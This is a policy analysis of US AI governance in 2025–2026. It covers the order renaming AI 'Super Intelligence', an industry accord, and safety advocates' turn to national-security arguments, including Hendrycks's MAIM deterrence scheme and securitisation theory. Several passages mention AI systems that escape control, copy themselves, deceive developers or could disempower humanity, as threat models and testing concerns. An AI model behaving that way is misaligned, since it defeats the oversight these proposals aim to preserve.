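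Giving the NSA so much of the work also means that nobody outside can catch its mistakes, because the agency helps set the threshold and then judges which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would require the government to reveal the benchmark.

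## What did the order renaming AI "super intelligence" change?

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that official US documents would call AI "super intelligence". He objected that the "use of the word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake", according to *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026), an article in The Week. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that he promised in the same speech to encourage the technology rather than rein it in.

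Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order mentions no other consultation. Trump signed the order on 29 September, a week after the speech.

### Same technology, same definition

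The order is number 14434, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump argues for the new name on the grounds that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old one came into use, and that they do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

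The old name comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. He used "artificial" to mean made by people, not fake. McCarthy and his co-authors hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, so it is hard to argue that anyone has gone beyond their vision. Trump has a better case that AI goes beyond imitation, since a system that finds a result no person knew is doing more than copying human thought.

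Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Where the rule applies, the executive branch will "no longer acknowledge" the old terms, according to the order as quoted in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and presidential actions keep their wording. The June order on testing frontier models therefore still refers to AI, and its voluntary process is unchanged.

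The order gave agencies a new name for the same technologies. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Under that law, AI is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Biden's Order 14110 and Trump's own Order 14179 had both used this definition.

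That could change, because Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress to put into law. Kratsios must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline fell on 28 November, and no proposal was public by 6 December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

The proposal could matter more than the change of name. Wiley Rein expects it to affect several laws, including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress replaced the current definition with one limited to the most powerful systems, programmes written for AI in general might no longer cover a hiring tool or a medical device. A wider definition could extend those programmes to ordinary software.

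Wiley Rein also expects Kratsios to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. He spoke there of economic growth and national competitiveness, and described American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement against harmful uses. He also argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Biden's 2023 order had promised to promote AI safety principles abroad, even among competitors, so on this point the speech departed further from 2023 policy than any change of name did.

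### New signs on old doors

By late October, the testing centre at NIST had its third name in under three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the previous name would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. Officials instead rearranged the words, which kept the abbreviation almost intact, moved "innovation" ahead of "standards" and put "advancing" in front of both.

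When Lutnick chose the previous name in June 2025, he also published a new list of duties. The Commerce Department does not appear to have done so this time. The new name may still mislead people who know "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI far beyond human ability. In 2023 they would have assumed a centre with this name was trying to build such a system. The name may not last, because Obernolte's bill would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

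NIST changed the heading of its main AI web page within a day of the order. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date but shows that it was last modified on 30 September 2026. It still lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, which many organisations use under that name.

The administration also has an official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." This repeats the race framing of the 2025 Action Plan with a new name for the goal. The site also applies the term to earlier policies. It lists Trump's July 2025 order on exporting the "American AI Technology Stack" under the heading "The American SI Stack", although the order keeps its old wording.

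Agencies have mostly complied, according to the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), but they often use both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. One is AXIS, short for AI-extended Interfacial Separations, so replacing "AI" would also change the acronym. Researchers may have chosen these names before September.

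The White House was slow to change as well. On 8 October Trump posted that people who say "artificial intelligence" are "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which credits Axios, reported that his own staff still used the term. Even the web page that carries the order has the menu entry "Lead the World in AI".

This mixed usage has no obvious effect on what agencies do. It is more likely to burden companies that must satisfy several authorities at once. International standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes all use "artificial intelligence", and Wiley Rein and Mills warn of friction if federal documents diverge from them. A contractor that sells the same product to a federal agency and to California may have to describe it to each in different terms.

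On 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" despite "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", as Giella quotes his order. Trump's order does not bind states, so the main effect of Newsom's is to keep state officials from following the federal example voluntarily.

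Congress is also free to ignore the new term. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. One member cannot speak for Congress, but his exception fairly identifies the problem with the new term, which also covers systems that are not close to that bar.

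### What would it mean to ban superintelligence?

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, describes Trump's term as an existing term of art. Giella quotes Guy Zidkia, the head of one AI company, who defines superintelligence as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Researchers have long used the word in discussing loss of control and existential risk.

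If a senator proposed banning superintelligence as researchers use the word, the ban would stop companies from building a particular, dangerous kind of system, and people could keep their chatbots. Under the federal government's definition, the ban would also cover chatbots, spam filters and software that recommends songs. Hardly anyone would support that, so an opponent could make the proposal look ridiculous just by using the official definition.

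Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already proposed a bill with almost exactly this aim, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A system would count as artificial superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Individuals who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

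The bill's first test sets a lower bar than the researchers' definition, because a system only has to equal people, not surpass the best of them. Its second test doesn't require broad excellence, so it could cover a system that was exceptional at hacking and persuasion but ordinary at everything else. The word's meaning therefore already varied somewhat before Trump adopted it. The table applies the three meanings to four systems.

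| System | Researchers' meaning | The bill | Order 14434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that can guide a novice in making a virus, but is otherwise mediocre | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Probably not yet | Arguable | Yes |
| System able to take control away from people | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so the government's term can't help anyone distinguish the systems that worry them from those that don't. The bill's ban on superintelligence would leave the virus case in the second row largely to other measures, although Sanders and Casar also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules.

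If Congress passed the bill, courts would apply the bill's own definition, so Trump's order would not change what the ban covers. The confusion is more likely to do harm in speeches, headlines and opinion polls, where definitions rarely appear. A pollster who asks whether the government should ban superintelligence may now get answers about two very different proposals, and could not easily tell which one each respondent meant.

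The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one lower-case word, while the order writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalised words. The spelling can help readers tell the terms apart, but the difference is lost in speech and isn't always kept in print. The headline of Giella's article, for example, calls Trump's change a "superintelligence rebrand".

There is only weak evidence that Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" to blunt calls for a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the proposal on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech. Sanders had taken part in a conference on AI legislation the week before, so the White House may have known the proposal was coming. But Trump let his followers vote on "superior intelligence", which would have been a strange choice to offer if he wanted to take over his opponents' term.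 His stated dislike of "artificial" is enough to explain the change.

The double meaning also affects the administration's slogans. Trump has said the United States is the leader in SI. In the order's sense, this is a claim about the whole American AI industry, and CAISI's comparisons with Chinese models offer some support for it. In the researchers' sense, it would mean the country is closest to building a system that people might not control. The promise to win a "race for Super Intelligence" is just as ambiguous. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* suggests the milder reading, since it refers to building the largest "SI ecosystem" and setting global standards. A foreign government that expects the worst could still read it as a plan to build superintelligence first.

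Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used "superintelligence" in its older sense. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and he urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. A federal official restating his warning in the approved language would use the same term for such a system that the Energy Department uses for software that helps chemists separate materials.

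One argument for the new name, made by Giella's interviewee Zidkia, is that it recognises the industry's move from specialised programs to more versatile systems. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Both views can be right, because a name can describe where a technology is going and still be a poor label for most of what it covers today. An agency that buys both spam filters and frontier models needs a way to distinguish them.

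Liam Lafferty, who founded a software company, objects that the change may turn a governance problem into a branding exercise. Mills reports that he worries it will distract from accountability, privacy and security. The name may matter less than he fears, since officials could rename the technology and still regulate it. Trump announced a set of promises about risk on the day he signed the order.

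### Hoax, accord and guardrails

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks and signed the naming order hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

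Company leaders signed a separate document that day, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The signers included Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They promised to set up internal controls for their frontier models, monitor how these work and correct failures. Outsiders are to assess those processes independently, and company boards are to oversee risks that include cybersecurity and biosecurity.

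Mills quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, which courts enforce, the accord is unenforceable. Vice President Vance treated its voluntary character as a virtue and, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

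The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden collected in July 2023. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI joined both, and both cover biological and cyber risks. In 2023 the companies agreed to let outsiders test their products, whereas under the 2026 accord, as Mills describes it, outsiders assess a company's processes for controlling its models. Such an assessment is less direct evidence that a model is safe, because a company could have an excellent process on paper and still release a model that helps people make weapons. But it can reveal other problems, such as staff who skip required tests.

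The accord covers biosecurity, including the virus case, while Trump's June order on frontier models dealt only with cyber abilities. The accord's reported terms do not mention deception or loss of control, but its list of risks is open-ended, so a board could add them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump again put an intelligence official in charge, as he had in June with the director of the NSA. Giella credits the group with recent guidance on AI compliance that the Justice Department published.

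Trump's tone continued to soften in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that early that month he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

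These remarks can be reconciled. Trump accepted that AI has dangers, and he was willing to have companies promise to control them and security officials watch for them. But he did not accept legal duties for companies, and he judged any guardrail by its effect on the race with China. Vance had taken much the same position in Paris in February 2025. The clearest change from September was that Trump no longer spoke as if the risks were invented.

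Sanders, by contrast, declared AI a "national emergency" in the first week of December and again called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 4 December, according to Giella, Trump added a milder caution while defending his favourite term. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that." He did not explain what "too super" meant. It could refer to hackers or lost jobs as easily as to a system that escapes control, but a name that emphasises the technology's power makes the question harder to avoid.

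## Why did AI safety advocates adopt national-security arguments?

Like officials, some AI safety advocates changed their vocabulary. In June 2024, seven months before Trump returned to office, a former OpenAI researcher who feared losing control of AI published an essay arguing that the United States had to beat China to superintelligence. Over the next two years, other safety advocates argued for deterrence, export controls and protection against spies.

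### A lead over China as a safety measure

People in AI safety circles already knew the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier work when he published his essay *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph according to Fortune (2025). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, in about 2027. In the introduction, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen.

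In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that people who worry about safety should care which country builds superintelligence first. He expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could do AI research, leading to superintelligence that would let the country that had it do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought China could compete because it builds power plants faster than the United States and could steal algorithms, or the weights of finished models, from poorly guarded American companies.

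Aschenbrenner argued that a large American lead over China would leave time for safety. If the two countries were two months apart, neither would dare to pause. With a two-year lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Once an American victory was certain, Washington could offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for rules on safety and proliferation. He thought hopes for an earlier treaty were "fanciful", because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months.

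This argument gives safety advocates a reason to support a race, but only if the lead is long and the leader is willing to use it to pause. In 2026, CAISI estimated that China was less than a year behind. Tighter security might lengthen the lead, but the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying that rivals would stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A president who has promised for years to win the race may also find it hard to announce a six-month pause.

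### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks proposed almost the opposite in a paper, "Superintelligence Strategy". The strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Hendrycks summarised the paper for the AI safety forum LessWrong in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

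The deterrence part rests on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name that alludes to the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks explained the reasoning in a podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). It goes like this:

1. A company with an AI that is good at AI research could run 100,000 copies of it, each working at a hundred times human speed. Superintelligence might follow in about a year.
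2. If the country where this happens loses control of the process, every other country is in danger.
3. If it keeps control, its rivals are still in danger, because a superintelligence might find ways to defeat their nuclear deterrents.
4. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case. They could spy on it, corrupt its training runs, disable its power plants or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres.
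5. Governments that expect this response will not make the attempt.

To keep such a standoff stable, the paper advises governments to agree on how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities and to let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

An official who thinks loss of control is science fiction can still accept this argument, because a superintelligence would threaten its owner's rivals even if it worked perfectly. One LessWrong commenter called this a big selling point.

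Other commenters doubted that sabotage would work. Cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than a few weeks, and a government could put its data centre deep underground. Outsiders might also be unable to tell whether a hidden project was still catching up with last year's chatbots or about to advance rapidly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became hard to sabotage by other means, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

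On secrecy, Hendrycks replied that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also said that China was probably not yet thinking in these terms. MAIM is therefore better understood as a forecast than a description of how governments behaved in 2025.

Nonproliferation, the part that deals directly with the virus case, is aimed at terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their weights, and models would have safeguards against misuse, which the paper compares to screening orders for synthetic DNA. Competitiveness covers military use of AI, making chips at home in case of a crisis over Taiwan, and legal rules for AI agents.

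Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both called superintelligence a matter of national security, but they disagreed about what to do. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win and expected a government-led project, which he described in *The Project*. Hendrycks thought rivals would sabotage any such project, and he no longer believed the United States could count on a large lead. The center's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, nevertheless told policymakers that the strategy would help "ensure U.S. leadership". That wording suited the new administration better than the paper's main idea, that a bid for dominance would endanger everyone.

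### Pre-deployment testing in new words

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 put pre-deployment testing under safety, and the tests covered self-copying and bias as well as weapons. In March 2025, Hendrycks proposed a narrower test. He told Frazier and colleagues that companies should have to "test their models for malicious use applications", which he thought would take about a week. He said safeguards against catastrophic misuse were easy to add and that people exaggerated the conflict between safety and competitiveness. By asking for a requirement, he went further than the voluntary promises the White House had obtained in 2023. But a test for malicious use measures what a bad person could do with a model, so it isn't designed to catch a model that copies itself or discriminates when nobody intends any harm.

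In May 2026, while the White House was considering its order on frontier models, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) polled Republican voters. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reported strong support for "national security testing" of advanced AI. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing before release.

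A month later the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, asked likely voters about government tests of AI systems before release. It told them the tests would focus on "national security risks" (AI Policy Institute, 2026). Yet the institute titled its report on the June survey *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It reported that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory "AI safety standards" to deregulation, and that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is meant to address loss of control, which the institute had not mentioned in its question about testing.

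The range of dangers widened again that summer, after the Hugging Face attack. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports how focus groups responded to a script that proposed tests by the Department of Energy. The script's list of dangers included AI acting by itself.

| Proposal | Purpose of the test | Dangers named | Obligation |
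|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Safety | Weapons, cyber, control of physical systems, self-copying, bias | Voluntary |
| Hendrycks, March 2025 | Preventing malicious use | Catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons | Required |
| AI Policy Institute question, June 2026 | National security | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear attacks, other dangerous uses | Companies work with government |
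| Engagious script, August 2026 | Finding "risks" | Catastrophic misuse, people using AI to gain control over others, AI acting by itself | Required |

A chatbot that could guide a novice through making a virus would be a concern under all four versions. A model that deceives its developers would be a concern under the second and third only if somebody were using it to do harm.

### Chips, stolen weights and a testing centre

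Safety advocates and China hawks agree most easily on export controls for chips. Safety advocates can support the controls because they limit how many groups can train a dangerous model, and hawks can support them because they hold back China's military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread among Biden administration officials after ChatGPT came out: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas gave Washington a reason to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. But they cannot explain the original controls, which the Commerce Department imposed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

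In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks gave chip controls a different emphasis. His main concern was keeping chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which he distinguished from keeping them away from powerful countries. He thought China and the United States could both support tracking chips, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own nuclear material. One commenter objected that terrorists were never going to build superintelligence before companies that spend billions on it. That is true, but a terrorist who wants a virus does not need superintelligence, and could use a stolen model instead of training one.

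Advocates also disagreed about how far to go in preventing theft. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought safety work in the United States would be mostly irrelevant if another country stole the weights of an AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that foreign powers had probably already penetrated the laboratories, and that Chinese components could hide "trojan horses" in American data centres. Hendrycks thought it more important to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders. He said keeping out a superpower would take years and would damage American competitiveness, since more than a tenth of the leading companies' top researchers are Chinese nationals.

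By January 2026, the argument about theft and misuse had become a slogan. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that powerful AI "requires safeguards and it cannot fall into the wrong hands".

The same kind of language helped advocates defend institutions. In June 2025, ARI welcomed CAISI as a continuation of the AI Safety Institute's core mission, and added that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI "began under the first Trump Administration". The institute dated from 2023, but tracing its work to Trump's first term gave Republicans a reason to see that work as their own.

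The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on many issues besides AI, used the administration's language to propose a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* justifies the centre mainly in terms of exports, standards and foreign competition. It argues that customers abroad will not adopt American AI unless they trust it, and that nobody can vouch for systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

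The proposed laboratory would still study much of what the old institute had called the science of AI safety, including interpretability (how models reach their outputs), robustness and control. Trump's Action Plan had recommended research on all three. A small version of the laboratory would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation's example for the full version was the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, about 13 times CAISI's allocation.

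### Belief, access and protecting institutions

Some advocates argue from national security because they think the dangers of AI are security dangers. Others want Republican officials to listen, or want to save a programme from closure. The same argument can serve all these purposes, so the evidence for any single motive is indirect.

Aschenbrenner probably wrote most of what he did because he believed it. He published under Biden, when advocates could speak freely about safety and had little need to disguise it as national security. Belief also fits Hendrycks, who said he treated AI as a "potentially catastrophic dual use technology, because that's what it is". His organisation had compared AI to nuclear war as early as 2023. He also told an administration committed to dominance that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage, an unlikely argument from someone who only wanted a hearing.

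Both texts came from people who had something to gain from officials taking AI more seriously, though this doesn't show that they were insincere. Aschenbrenner went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Fortune. Hendrycks advises xAI, and Scale AI sells its services to governments.

The way advocates presented their ideas shows more clearly that they wanted access. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he wanted a plan to be "lying around" when officials began asking what to do. He expected more officials to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", people who think AI could transform the economy within the decade. A LessWrong commenter noted that Hendrycks and his co-authors had connections to both parties, since Schmidt had been influential in the Biden years and xAI was close to Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Talk of leadership also suits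 a Republican audience. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans consider it important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats.

ARI's response to the renaming is the clearest case of advocates protecting an institution. Complaining about the loss of the word "safety" would have made it harder to ask for more resources for the same staff.

### The dispute among advocates

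Aschenbrenner's essay quickly met resistance within his own community. Deogin's *Against Aschenbrenner* (July 2024) accused him of promoting "a dangerous narrative of national securitisation". In international relations theory, securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Deogin argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe. The post drew on the scholar Nathan Sears, who blamed the failure to remove existential threats in the twentieth century on a preference for defending the nation over humanity.

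The moderator who promoted Hendrycks's post on LessWrong had a similar complaint, that both texts presented what their writers wanted as inevitable, apparently in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The moderator promoted the post anyway, as a good attempt to explain the dangers of AGI to national security officials. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more broadly that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes regulation very hard to defend.

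People who disliked the national-security framing often accepted the policies. Aschenbrenner and Nick Whitaker wrote a playbook on AI policy for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with most of its proposals but not with their framing, according to Phib's *Zvi on A Playbook for AI Policy at the Manhattan Institute*.

Reactions to the idea of attacking data centres show how much presentation can matter. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to use air strikes against data centres that broke an international ban. Opponents mocked him, and one commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recalled being told that the remark was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also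 discussed physical attacks on data centres, and a commenter who works in Washington policy circles said that the gaffe there would be to rule out force against a major threat.

That commenter thought Yudkowsky had failed to write for a national security audience. Another said his idea would have looked practical if he had explained how to reach an agreement, track chips and escalate in stages. Comparing the two proposals doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because a former head of Google put his name to the second and AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

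Some participants thought advocates didn't need a single message. One regretted that they used to treat the reputation of "safety as a whole" as something they all shared and any one of them could damage. Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and campaigners for a pause could each make their own case to different people.

### What message tests have found

Advocates argue about wording with more confidence than the experiments justify. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment in which every participant was told that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a version of a news article that urged the United States to stay ahead, quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war, or quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of humanity.

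The articles barely changed people's views, except that Musk's warning reduced support for more military investment by 27%. People's answers about racing and cooperating were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), which suggests that they saw less conflict between the two than strategists do. Because the control group had also read about an arms race, the experiment could not measure the effect of the race framing.

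*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

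This gives some support to advocates who talk to Republicans about weapons instead of extinction. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people. The six themes also did not include competition with China. For persuading the general public, the results favour talking about jobs and children over any kind of security.

Engagious's focus groups in July and August 2026 suggest that events may matter more than framing. Conservatives and liberals took part in separate groups of men and women. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August it described the Hugging Face attack instead, and both conservatives and liberals found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips.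 Some conservative men feared that rules would bind only the United States, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference between them. Participants had also supported the proposed policies in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

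Opinion polls give little sign that Republican voters needed to hear a word other than "safety". Gallup found that 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that slowed development. In an April 2026 Change Research survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others. Security wording also had broad support. In a January 2025 poll, AI Policy Institute (2025) described cybersecurity requirements as protection against "foreign adversaries like China", and 64% of respondents supported them while 15% opposed them, with almost no difference between the parties. Every respondent saw the wording that mentioned China, so the poll cannot show whether mentioning it helped.

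Advocates who changed their wording were mostly trying to reach officials, the group for which there is the least evidence. In the closest experiment, in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry with China and another about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

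*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* measured legislators' engagement with emails by counting clicks on links and registrations for a webinar. According to its abstract, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, compared with the background email. Legislators responded equally to messages about competition and ethics, regardless of party. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT, and it didn't measure how legislators voted. No published experiment has compared the effects of "safety" and "security" on federal officials, so the belief that the new wording persuades them rests on advocates' own impressions.

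## Does arguing from national security strengthen or weaken AI safeguards?

Safety advocates who persuade officials that AI is a matter of national security can't control how those officials respond. Officials might order tests of dangerous models, but they might also classify the results or cancel rules for fear of falling behind China. People who study AI policy disagree about which response is more likely, and events in 2025 and 2026 tested some of their predictions.

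### How an issue becomes a security issue

The dispute draws on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that something becomes a security issue only when someone presents it as one and others agree, however dangerous it is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism but have not led governments to suspend civil rights or go to war.

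The process starts when a speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a valued "referent object", usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that ordinary politics would not allow. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which the shared sense of threat enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures". A speaker who fails to convince the audience has made only a "securitising move".

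The audience is one of the least developed parts of securitization theory, according to the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*. The theory's founders said little about who belongs to the audience or how to tell whether it has agreed. Later scholars distinguished moral support from formal support. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair failed to win moral support from the British public but secured formal support from Parliament.

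An early attempt to limit state AI laws depended on Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose an arms race with China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The moratorium did not become law. In December, Trump moved against state AI laws by executive order, which did not require a vote in Congress.

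### From protecting humanity to protecting the nation

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) found security arguments in many American texts written before officials replaced "safety" with "security" in 2025. They labelled passages in 25 documents by government bodies, technical experts and news media. They count the 2023 statement on extinction as securitisation because it presented humanity as under threat, put AI beside nuclear war and called for urgent action.

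They also found a milder kind, which treats AI as a risk to manage through regulation rather than an enemy to defeat. Their main example is Biden's Executive Order 14110. About 20% of the labels they applied to it concerned regulation, and under 2% concerned militarisation. For a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, about 3% of the labels concerned regulation and about 11% concerned militarisation.

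If this account is right, officials were already alarmed about AI before 2025, but that year their concern shifted from a technology that might harm everyone to a rival that might overtake the United States.

Buzan and his colleagues were mainly worried that security claims would free governments from ordinary limits on their power. The claims made in 2025 also depart from the theory because they were mostly about freeing companies from limits. Claims that would free the government from limits appeared a year later.

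| | Removing rules, 2025 | Testing and restricting models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Trump and Vance | White House and security officials |
| Referent object | American leadership in AI | Banks, computer networks and national security |
| Threat | China, and regulation at home and abroad | Attackers with powerful models |
| Formal consent needed | None to revoke an order, but Congress to override state laws | None for a voluntary programme |
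| Measures | Revoking Order 14110 and reviewing the work done under it | A secret threshold, an unpublished framework and export controls on two models |

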